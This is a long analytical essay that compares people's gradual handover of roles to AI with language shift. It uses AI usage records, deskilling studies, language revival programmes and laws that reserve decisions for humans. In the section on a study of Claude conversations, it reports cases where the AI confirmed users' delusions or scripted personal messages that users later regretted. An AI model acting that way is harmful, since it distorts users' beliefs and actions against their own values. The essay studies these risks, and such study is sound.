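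Even an employer who tests people regularly can be misled by looking only at the gap between their scores with and without AI. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives an example in which people's scores with AI fall from 90 to 85, while their scores without it fall from 80 to 70. The benefit of AI appears to have grown from 10 points to 15, although people have become worse both with and without it. Tests without AI would show the decline, but not how good these people would have become if they had never used it. Measuring that would require a comparison group that worked without AI throughout, and fewer people will agree to join one as AI becomes normal.

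These trials all measure what individuals can do, not how much influence they have. A government could test influence when it introduces AI to decide benefit claims. It could start with randomly chosen offices, leave human staff in charge elsewhere, and compare how often claimants get a mistake corrected or an unfair rule changed. But the government would still depend on people's taxes and votes during the trial, so the results could not show how it would treat people if it no longer depended on them.

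## Records of AI taking over tasks in use

AI companies keep records of users' requests, so they can see what people delegate outside experiments. If the handover of roles resembles the shift in Oberwart, people will probably share a task with AI before they leave it to AI, and different people will probably hand over tasks in roughly the same order.

Company records mainly cover the tasks people hand over to AI, whereas gradual disempowerment is mainly about people losing the power to take decisions back. Someone who has AI translate a letter hands over a task, but the original text determines most of what the translation will contain. Someone who asks AI for a website and accepts whatever it produces also hands over decisions about content and design. Both can still do the next one themselves or hire a person. They lose that option only if, for example, nobody is left who could do the work,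 or somebody else controls whether AI does it.

### Which tasks people hand over whole

Records of chats with Anthropic's model Claude do not show a steady move towards handing over whole tasks. Anthropic calls a conversation "directive" if the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In the January report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of directive conversations on its chat service rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. In February 2026, people worked with Claude collaboratively in 53% of chats, slightly more than in November, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

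Part of the reason may be that programmers took their work elsewhere. The March report by Anthropic (2026) describes coding tasks moving from the chat service to the API, which lets software send requests to Claude, often without a person involved in each one. Suppose people make 100 requests in chat, 40 of them for code, and fully delegate 60% of the coding requests and 20% of the others, or 36% overall. If half the coding requests then move to the API, where people fully delegate all of them, and the rates in chat stay the same, the overall share in chat falls to 30%, although the share across both services rises to 44%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the drop in November affected most kinds of work. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory of earlier chats, also encouraged people to work more collaboratively.

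Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate far more. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025), 77% of their use is automation, defined broadly enough to include conversations where a person only asks for corrections. Customer service is a common use, including automated help with bills and payments.

How much people delegate also varies with the product. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations scored lowest, and apps, websites and games scored highest. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude decided more in Claude Code, a tool that carries out long tasks by itself, than in chat and a related product. A blog post typically took 13 rounds in chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The difference remained when both products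 ran the same model. The tool may change people's habits, or people who want to delegate may choose that tool.

OpenAI's records give the clearest evidence that some professions adopt AI agents before others. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied use of Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. In January 2026, Codex rather than ChatGPT already produced more than half of the text that OpenAI's own engineers generated with AI, but the share was close to zero in the legal and recruiting departments. In those departments it reached about 20% by early April and then rose to 75% within a month. Other companies seem to be following. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that between February and August, the number of weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 108-fold in legal work (from a very small base), 41-fold in sales and fivefold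 in engineering.

This fits the expectation that people hand over roles one domain at a time, starting with software and then other office work. However, OpenAI designed Codex for programming, and code is easier to check than a contract. OpenAI also held training sessions and pushed staff across the company to use the tool. The figures compare the use of two AI tools and do not measure how much work people still do without AI. A lawyer who writes 95 pages without AI and five with Codex counts as using Codex for everything.

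In Oberwart, Gal found a more specific pattern, in which individuals switched languages with their conversation partners in the same order. Neither company has published an equivalent table showing which tasks each user shares with AI and which they hand over. The evidence on how individuals change is mixed. People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, which is the opposite of what a steady progression from sharing to delegating would produce. But early users may always have worked differently, and those who disliked the results may have left.

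Newcomers seem to use AI more, which fits the comparison with Oberwart's young women. Six months after a company adopted ChatGPT, its early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than its executives. The difference could also come from the type of work, since junior employees write more first drafts.

Unlike German in many Oberwart families, AI did not reach the home last. Personal matters make up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends, excluding those in its programming tools. However, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task at work as outside work, where they mostly asked for information.

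Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that decisions accounted for 21.6% of US work requests, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. People who ask for advice keep the formal right to decide, but whether they use it depends on how often they reject the advice, which these figures do not measure.

### What one company cannot see

The most serious gap in these records is work done without AI, which a study like Gal's would have to include. A person who switches to a competitor's product also looks the same in the records as one who has gone back to working without AI.

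Looking at only one of a company's products can give a misleading picture of AI use. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests to consumer ChatGPT. This does not necessarily mean that people used AI less at work, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and Codex, where much of that work may have gone.

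Companies also know little about what happens to the output. The amount of text Codex produces does not measure completed work or economic value (Virtualization Review, 2026). Johnston and colleagues use a more useful measure, the time an experienced person would need for the task. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An AI model estimated these times from the requests of a small sample of users, and users may discard the work they request. Still, errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain all of a twelvefold increase in five months.

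### When people hand over their judgement

A person can hand over a judgement to an AI without handing over any work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, or press them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they otherwise would not. Or the person might know what they think but ask the system to write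 their public comment, and submit one that does not express their position.

Researchers usually cannot tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion of users' beliefs, value judgements and actions. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe if, for instance, Claude confirms a delusion. For value judgements, it is severe if the user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude, and for actions, it is severe if the user leaves Claude many decisions in different parts of life.

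Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and actions occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The model's grades were approximate. On a test set, over 95% were within one level of a human's, but a model could meet that standard while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones.

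Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or society, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. A few users later regretted sending such messages and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and that they had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

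Researchers studied change over time using conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. The cause is unknown. Anthropic had released two new models around then, but different people may also have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which may mean that people freely choose to rely on AI and like it. They could easily have closed the chat, so they were freer to refuse than an employee whose manager grades AI use. But a free choice also requires a fair idea of its consequences. If the AI wrongly confirms a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them, the user may be delighted, and their approval then results from a false belief. A user who asks for a script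 for a difficult message at least knows that they are not writing it themselves.

The user also gives a thumbs-up before the partner has replied to the message, and so before seeing the consequences. Sharma and colleagues think the ratings may reflect short-term preferences, but also consider that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Asking the same users a month later would help distinguish the two. If they were still glad and would make the same choice again, that would be better evidence of a free choice than the original rating.

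### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

The stages of a handover are seldom written down, but they have been for an AI system that has prescribed acne treatments in Utah since 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the state-approved pilot, run by the company Nolla Health. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

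For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription, so the AI system does the task but a person makes the decision. For the next 400 patients, the AI system decides and the physician reviews its decisions afterwards, so a patient may already have used the wrong cream by the time anyone objects. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample, and no doctor sees most of the decisions. Utah can end the pilot and patients can visit a doctor, so both can still take the decision back from the AI system.

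The early checks cover few patients, so they can miss uncommon mistakes. If an AI system made a mistake with 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none among the first 100. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among the first 500. Later checks can also miss mistakes if the sample is small. If a physician read 20 prescriptions a week and 1% contained a mistake, the sample would include at least one mistake in about 18% of weeks. This may be acceptable for acne creams, but Utah already lets another company's AI system renew nearly 200 common medications, for which some mistakes could do more harm.

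Companies are also checking less of what AI does, without a regulator setting the timetable. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. They still have the formal power to overrule any of the agents' work, but they can use it only on work they notice.

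### Polish doctors on days without AI

Losing a skill does not necessarily disempower anyone. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation. They count such a loss as disempowering only if the person needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge what they value or act on those values. That is reasonable for the navigator's own choices, but it leaves out dependence on whoever runs the satellites. In a hospital, patients also rely on the doctor's unaided skill when the AI system is unavailable or wrong.

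Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors' skill at finding adenomas during colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and doctors look for them by examining the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the system. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

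A fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex.

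With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked unaided before AI arrived. The gap could be chance, but if AI helps and the only other change was a loss of unaided skill, one would expect a higher figure. Something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

Doctors who had done thousands of examinations are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight things, a habit that could fade sooner than lost skill could be regained. A trial could test both explanations by randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI throughout and the others to work with it until the last few months, then without it.

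### Call centres and workers' share of income

If AI takes over a whole role, the number of people paid to do it should eventually fall. Revelio Labs (2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

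The Philippines, a major centre of the industry, is an exception. Its industry association reported that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026), in The Straits Times. The association has an incentive to report growth, and its figure includes firms that do other office work. But both trends could be real. Suppose a call costs $2 when handled by AI, $6 by an American worker and $1.50 by a Filipino worker. A company that wants to save money would replace the American worker with AI or the Filipino worker, but would have no reason yet to replace the Filipino worker with AI. AI would then take over roles country by country, starting where wages are highest, as well as task by task.

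A role can also shrink without anyone losing a job. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies. Few of them described layoffs, but many of the changes they described involved reduced hiring, which fits the payroll evidence on young workers. All the companies were Anthropic customers, so they do not represent the whole economy.

The broadest measure is employees' share of national income. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the United States. The year was on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), in the International Business Times. The share was several points higher around 2000 and had fallen a long way before ChatGPT existed. Economists have blamed that earlier decline on trade,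 weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies, among other things. Replacing human work with AI would also be expected to lower the share.

The AI boom can also lower pay's share of gross income without AI replacing anyone. Gross income includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, and data-centre chips lose value quickly. If pay is $50 out of an income of $100, and an extra $2 of income goes towards replacing chips, pay's share falls from 50% to about 49%, even though everyone's pay is unchanged.

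If total pay grows by 2% in a year and total income by 4%, pay's share of income falls from 50% to about 49%. That would be relative disempowerment at most, and only if income brings influence. Tax revenue is a more direct measure of whether a government still needs people's work. Income and payroll taxes on individuals still supply most of the US federal government's revenue.

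## Programmes to revive languages and protect human practice

People have tried to revive declining languages since the nineteenth century, through schools, laws and broadcasting, and by speaking them to their own children. Efforts to keep people in roles that AI could fill are much newer, and most have produced rules but few measured results. The language programmes have run long enough for researchers to compare their results with their aims.

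### Fishman's eight levels

Joshua Fishman set out the best-known plan for reviving a language in his 1991 book *Reversing Language Shift*. He graded languages on a scale of eight levels, the Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale, with 8 as the worst. This version follows the plain wording of Lewis and Simons (2010), in *Assessing Endangerment*:

| Level | Who uses the language, and for what |
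|---|---|
| 8 | Only the grandparents' generation still speaks it |
| 7 | Parents can speak it with their elders but do not pass it on |
| 6 | All generations speak it, and children learn it as their first language |
| 5 | People also write it throughout the community |
| 4 | Schools teach children to read and write it |
| 3 | People use it at work in the region, including with outsiders |
| 2 | Regional media and government services use it |
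| 1 | National media, government, employers and higher education use it |

Fishman thought level 6 was decisive. A school can teach a child a language, but if that child grows up and speaks another one at home, the school has to start again with the next generation. He therefore advised activists to get families speaking the language to children at home before campaigning for television channels and official status. According to *Can policies improve language vitality?*, a study of the Sámi languages in Sweden and Norway, he did not mean the levels to be followed strictly in order. But he warned that measures to raise a language's prestige would have limited or short-lived effects if families were not yet passing it on.

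Fishman's advice to secure the home first is hard to follow, because endangered languages lack informal use between parents and children. He wrote that "they need exactly what they do not have and cannot easily get". Romaine (2006), in *Planning for the Survival of Linguistic Diversity*, quotes this and doubts that Fishman's plan suits most small languages. When Fishman reviewed a dozen cases ten years after his book, he found no dramatic successes. Romaine adds that hardly any movement has followed Fishman's advice. That makes his theory difficult to test, because failures of the opposite approach do not prove that his would have worked.

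### Five attempts at revival

Hebrew is the most successful revival, but it did not follow Fishman's order. For well over a thousand years, Jews prayed, studied and wrote in Hebrew, but hardly anyone spoke it at home. From the 1880s, teachers in Jewish farming settlements in Palestine began teaching ordinary subjects in it. Their pupils took it home and later spoke it to their own children. The settlers needed a common language because they had grown up with Yiddish, Russian, Arabic and others. They were also building new schools, unions and eventually a state that could use Hebrew. In a 2011 survey by Israel's statistics office, about half of all adults named Hebrew as their mother tongue. Most of the others were Arabic speakers or immigrants. Hebrew became secure when parents used it, as Fishman would expect, but school and literacy came first.

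Ireland has relied on schools to revive Irish since independence in 1922. According to the 2022 census results in the CSO's *Irish Language and the Gaeltacht*, two thirds of people aged 6 to 19 can speak Irish, but only 30% of those aged 30 to 34 can. Parents usually fill in the form for their children and may overstate their ability, which could explain part of the gap. Of the 1.87 million people who said they could speak Irish, 473,000 never did and another 554,000 did so only in education. MultiLingual's *The changing Irish language demographic* describes a 2010 government plan to raise the number of daily speakers from about 90,000 to 250,000 by 2030. In 2022, just under 72,000 people spoke Irish daily outside education, slightly fewer than in 2016. Even in the Gaeltacht, the districts that the state recognises as Irish-speaking, only 31% of those who could speak the language did so every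 day. The census does not record what language parents speak to their children, but Romaine concludes that schools have taught people Irish without leading them to use it in daily life or pass it on.

Wales also expanded teaching in Welsh and added a Welsh television channel and legal rights to public services in the language. The Welsh Government's *Welsh language data from the Annual Population Survey* reports that 27.3% of people could speak Welsh and 14.5% spoke it daily in the year to March 2026. But the census, which the Welsh Government considers the better source, shows a fall from 582,400 speakers in 2001 to 538,300 in 2021. People answer the survey to an interviewer, which may make them more willing to say they speak Welsh. The survey's daily figure also includes schoolchildren. About 10% of adults aged 25 and over say they use Welsh every day, while less than 2% of people in Ireland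 speak Irish daily outside education, The Journal reports. By census figures, Wales has about half Ireland's share of speakers, but daily use is far more common in Wales.

In the 2011 census, about four in five children aged 3 or 4 in Wales spoke Welsh if both parents did, but fewer than half did if only one parent spoke it. Jones (2012), in *A statistical overview of the Welsh language*, says that homes "reproduce" speakers, while schools "produce" them from children who have not learned Welsh at home. Schools have to produce many speakers because about a third of those who spoke Welsh at 15 in 1991 had left Wales by 25. Jones estimated that nearly 30% of pupils would need to speak Welsh to keep speakers at around 20% of the whole population.

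The Basque programme began with parents who set up schools under Franco's dictatorship, at first in secret. After 1979 a new regional government made Basque official, let parents choose schools that taught in it, and required it for many public jobs. Across the wider Basque Country, which includes Navarre and part of France, the share of people who know the language rose from 22.4% in 1991 to 30.2% in 2021. But the share who express themselves most easily in Basque rose only from 7.7% to 7.9%, according to the Basque magazine Argia. Observers who listened to people in the street heard 12.6% of them speaking Basque in 2021, a share that Argia notes had barely changed since 2016.

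According to the Basque Government, 90.6% of people aged 16 and over in 2021 who had two Basque-speaking parents had received the language at home, compared with 46% of those whose mother alone spoke it and 37% of those whose father alone did. Marriage to non-speakers may reduce the number of speakers less than these figures suggest. If 100 speakers marry each other and each couple has two children, about 91 of their 100 children receive Basque. If they all marry non-speakers and each couple again has two children, about 83 of their 200 children receive it. But each of those children has a parent who doesn't speak Basque, and perhaps most of their neighbours don't either.

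In 1975 fewer than 5% of Māori children spoke Māori, according to *New Te Reo Statistics An Early Birthday Present* by Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori. The turning point was the *kōhanga reo*, or language nest, a kind of preschool introduced in 1982 where older speakers looked after small children in Māori. Schools that taught in Māori followed, and the language became official in 1987. By 2023 New Zealand had a record 213,849 speakers, but *State of Te Reo Māori Report* warns that people are using the language more in public and less at home. The proportion of speakers among members of Māori tribes barely changed between 2013 (18.4%) and 2023 (18.6%), according to RNZ (2024), so the growth in numbers mostly reflects a larger population.

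Fishman was right that schools and official status do not by themselves restore a language to the home, but they achieve more than a little. More than a third of adult Basque speakers are new speakers, who did not get the language from their parents, and people have to learn Basque somewhere before they can pass it on at home.

### Learners from documents and classrooms

The Miami of Oklahoma had to begin below the bottom of Fishman's scale because their language, Myaamia, was almost completely dormant by the 1960s. Since the 1990s they have relearned it from documents, including dictionaries that French missionaries compiled around 1700. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the tribe, taught himself from such records and raised his children with the language. Leonard reports that many Miami people now use it. Their use could range from a greeting to a whole day's conversation, so this is not yet a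 return to level 6, but it shows that a dormant language can be at least partly revived. Lewis and Simons added a "dormant" level to the scale partly because communities like this one objected to the word "extinct".

The Miami needed only a few determined families to start reviving their language, but keeping a larger language at its present size takes a steady supply of learners. Kandler, Unger and Steele (2010) fitted a model to census figures for Scottish Gaelic and estimated that about 860 English speakers a year would have to learn it to make up for families that did not pass it on. A rough calculation gives a number of the same order of magnitude. If 60,000 speakers live for 75 years each, about 800 die every year. If homes raise 300 new speakers a year, classes have to supply the other 500 each year for as long as home transmission stays the same.

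They also applied the diglossia model, which reserves a domain for Gaelic. In a simplified version, suppose that each year the community loses 2% of its bilingual people because families do not replace them, while 0.1% of those who speak only English learn Gaelic for the reserved domain. The bilingual share of the population, whatever its starting level, eventually settles at about 4.8%, where the gains equal the losses. Without the reserved domain, the same losses eventually reduce it to zero.

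A reserved domain can stabilise the number of speakers, but it may be the only place where they use the language. The linguist Conchúr Ó Giollagáin estimated that no more than 11,000 people on the Scottish islands, where Gaelic speakers are most concentrated, still belonged to a community that used the language every day, according to the Scottish language centre SCILT. The 2011 census had counted 58,000 speakers in all of Scotland. Ó Giollagáin argued that policy focused too much on new learners in cities, and that Gaelic might survive only as a language of school and heritage.

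### Why more people learn a language than use it

A government can pay teachers, but two people can only converse in a language if both speak it and each knows that the other does. If 30.2% of people speak Basque and people meet at random, about 9% of pairs and under 3% of groups of three will consist entirely of Basque speakers. A group usually switches to Spanish if even one person does not understand Basque.

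A shortage of other speakers cannot fully explain why people don't use Basque more. When the share of speakers rose from 22.4% to 30.2%, the share of random pairs who could speak Basque together nearly doubled, from 5% to 9%. If people had used it whenever they could, use should have grown faster than knowledge, but it did not. New speakers often find Spanish easier, and friends who first met in Spanish tend to keep speaking it. Fluency probably matters more than the number of speakers. Over half of Ireland's Irish speakers say they do not speak it well, while 90% of those who use it daily outside education speak it well or very well. Some of that difference arises because practice improves fluency.

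In a survey for the Welsh Language Commissioner, young people in Wales said they mostly used English online because it was easier and reached more people (Wightwick, 2025, *Survey finds 'limited' use of Welsh language outside of schools*). A committee of the Welsh parliament found that too many people lacked the confidence, opportunities or places to use Welsh (Nation.Cymru, 2026, *Welsh Government called to act*).

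Public bodies can create some of those opportunities by hiring staff who speak the language, but they cannot choose who people live with. In the Basque autonomous region, 27.4% of adults use Basque at least as much as Spanish with local government workers, but only 19.9% do so at home, according to Eustat's *Use Basque as much as or more than Spanish* (2023).

The revivals that went furthest had advantages that a language programme cannot easily provide. Hebrew was useful to immigrants who had no other language in common, whereas nearly every speaker of Irish, Welsh, Basque or Māori can manage in another language. Hebrew also had the support of new institutions. Quebec, which successfully defended French from the 1970s, acted early, when more than 80% of its people had French as their mother tongue and French speakers already ran most of the provincial administration. Where speakers live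 also matters. In the province of Gipuzkoa, 30.6% of people in the street were speaking Basque, compared with 9.4% in neighbouring Bizkaia. In Wales, the chance that two speakers would meet at random fell during the 1990s, even though the number of speakers rose, because they were more spread out. Prochazka and Vogl's finding that schools made little difference in Carinthia fits this pattern.

Strong boundaries can replace some of these advantages. In New York, ultra-Orthodox Jews have kept Yiddish, while secular activists who loved it have mostly lost it. Fishman credited the barriers the religious communities maintain against the outside world. Few families would accept so much separation to keep a language.

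### Whose preferences a revival serves

Some critics say revival serves activists who want families to keep a language those families would give up. The writer Kenan Malik, whom Romaine quotes and disputes, argued that such campaigns try to "preserve the unpreservable" and would leave minorities outside modern life. The survey of young people in Wales also found that a significant minority had negative attitudes to Welsh.

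In a YouGov poll, 72% of people in Wales said it was at least somewhat important for children to learn Welsh at school. This is only modest evidence of support, since approving of lessons for other people takes no effort. Basque parents who chose a Basque-language school when a Spanish one was available showed a stronger preference, although they also had a practical reason, because some public jobs require Basque.

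The objection is strongest when a programme removes a choice. Hebrew displaced the languages that Jewish immigrants brought with them, sometimes under heavy social pressure, and later generations lost several languages as one was revived. The objection is much weaker when a programme makes a choice easier, for example by opening a preschool that no single family could afford. Parents who stop using a language because too few others speak it may not be getting what they want either. Leonard's answer is to let the community set the goals. If the Miami want their language for ceremonies and family life, doing their taxes in English does not mean the revival has failed.

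### Protecting practice in schools and cockpits

Organisations that protect human practice from automation face similar choices. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium for children up to the eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two thirds of the city's pupils. Los Angeles restricted access for students of all ages while it reviews its safeguards. According to K-12 Dive, it had previously let students aged 13 and over use approved tools after some instruction.

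*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes how hard such a ban is to carry out. Graphics programs, translation tools and software that reads text aloud may all contain generative AI. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summary that Google puts above its search results, but they can hardly avoid reading it. The Los Angeles ban applies to district-issued devices, according to Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, so a student with a phone can still have AI write an essay at home.

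The bans are three months old, too recent for any results on learning. In the Turkish trial, pupils who practised with ordinary GPT-4 later did worse in exams, but those who got only hints did not. This suggests that a ban on both kinds of help would prevent the harm but also take away the hints, which did no harm in the trial. New York could measure the effect of its ban by testing its eighth-graders without AI and comparing their progress with that of pupils in similar cities that have no ban. If New York's pupils did no better, AI use at home might be the reason.

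Both policies grew out of parents' worries, but parents disagree. One expert Klein interviewed would rather let schools or communities decide than impose one rule on a district as large as Los Angeles. Language planners face the same difficulty when families want different things.

Airlines have much longer experience. In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after its autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the aircraft. The US aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights. Since 2019 it has also required airline pilots to train in a simulator on hand-flown manoeuvres such as recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

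Practice seems to preserve manual flying skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who land several times a day, flew it more accurately than long-haul pilots, who may land only a few times a month, though the two groups could also differ in other ways.

A rule that requires unaided practice can protect the wrong part of a skill. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even though they rarely used these skills. They had more trouble working out where they were without the moving map, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. A pilot could log hours of manual flying and still rely on the computer for this kind of thinking. Park and colleagues' simulated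 rule, under which people do 20% of their tasks unaided, has the same weakness because it counts tasks without distinguishing the kinds of thinking they involve.

### Roles reserved for people

Some laws protect people's authority to make decisions, whether or not they keep the skill to make them well. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by a computer alone. A California law that took effect in 2025 requires a doctor or other qualified professional to make the final decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Illinois went further that year and reserved psychotherapy for licensed humans, who may use AI for administrative tasks.

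The results so far are discouraging. In a 2022 study of 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms, Ben Green, who studies government technology, found that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. They often fail to notice the algorithm's mistakes, and sometimes overrule it when it is right. The Illinois law restricts therapists and companies that sell therapy, but people can still describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot instead.

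Chess and Go need no such law. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet more people play chess online now than ever, and tournaments ban computer help during games. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950 and found that move quality had been nearly flat for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo. Players also tried more new moves. Because the study used an AI system to judge quality, part of the rise may reflect players imitating AI. Lee retired in 2019 and said that even the best human could no longer be number one.

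Chess survives even though computers play it better, because people want to play it or watch other people play it. Few people care in the same way whether a human handles their insurance claim. Customers who do prefer a human, perhaps for a funeral speech or a portrait, could keep some professions alive, but this would not give the practitioners any power over institutions. The world chess champion has fame and prize money but no such power, because no government depends on chess.

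These protections do different things, so success at one can hide failure at another.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | What it can leave unprotected | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools that teach in a minority language | Skill | Use at home | More speakers, little growth in home use |
| Official status for a language | Status | Skill and daily use | Weak without other support |
| School bans on AI | Practice during lessons | Practice at home | None yet |
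| Manual flying practice | Control of the aircraft | Navigation and diagnosis | Some evidence that practice preserves skill |
| Laws that require a human decision | Formal authority | The judgement behind it | People often fail to catch errors |
| Tournaments that ban computer help | Use and status | Influence outside the game | Play has grown, and Go skill has risen |

Acemoglu and colleagues' idea is to protect the stock of knowledge that everyone draws on by withholding AI advice until that stock recovers. No government has tried this.

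### A signature without a judgement

Road signs in Ireland give place names in Irish and English, and politicians often open speeches with a few words of Irish. But the 2022 census found more than 70 towns with no daily Irish speakers. The law can keep Irish on these towns' signs because doing so takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to speak the language.

A human decision can become a similar formality. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a computer system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account and said the system speeded up payment for routine procedures. If the figures are right, the doctors signed the refusals without time to read them, so a law requiring a doctor's signature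 on each one would have changed nothing for the patients.

This can happen without anyone intending it. An official who spends ten minutes on each case can judge 48 in an eight-hour day. If an AI system prepares 2,000 cases a day and the official must sign them all, that leaves about 14 seconds for each. The official still has the authority to refuse a case, but too little time to judge which ones to refuse. After some years, the official may also lose the skill of judging cases.

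Courts can examine whether the person who signs a decision actually made it. In December 2023, the European Union's highest court ruled in a case about a German credit-scoring company that a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides. Regulators could also limit how many cases one person may sign in a day, or insert faulty decisions to see whether anyone stops them. If an official signed 20 out of 20 planted mistakes, the rule requiring a human signature would not be preserving human judgment.

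## Where the comparison fails

Language shift changes the language people use in their roles, while a handover to AI reduces the number of roles people hold. Parents in Oberwart who put German first helped to end the use of Hungarian in their town, but their children could argue with a landlord, join a union or run for mayor in German. People who use AI don't join a new community by doing so. The same 1,000 voters still run a town after 200 of them change their language, but if an AI system takes over 200 of the town's 1,000 official posts, people are left with 800.

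Speaking the new language does not guarantee membership in the society that speaks it. Congress did not make all Native Americans born in the United States citizens until 1924, and some states kept many of them from voting for decades afterwards, however good their English was. People can also gain influence by using AI, for example when it drafts a complaint for someone who cannot afford a lawyer. The AI case is still more worrying, because a handover to AI can shrink the total influence that people hold. In a language shift, influence moves from some people to others, and the families who lose their language may end up with more influence.

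### What a worker can withhold

A community that loses its language may lose songs, place names, knowledge of local plants and part of its sense of who it is, but it keeps the ability to strike. Factory workers in Oberwart could stop work as effectively in German as in Hungarian. But if AI drives 90 of a city's 100 buses, a strike by the remaining drivers stops only ten.

Kulveit and colleagues trace public education and wider voting rights partly to states' need for skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. According to the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, AI that replaces labour gives societies less reason to care about people and entrenches those who already hold power. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, David Duvenaud added that labour is a kind of insurance. Someone who loses their savings today can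 usually earn more, but they may never recover if nobody will pay for their work.

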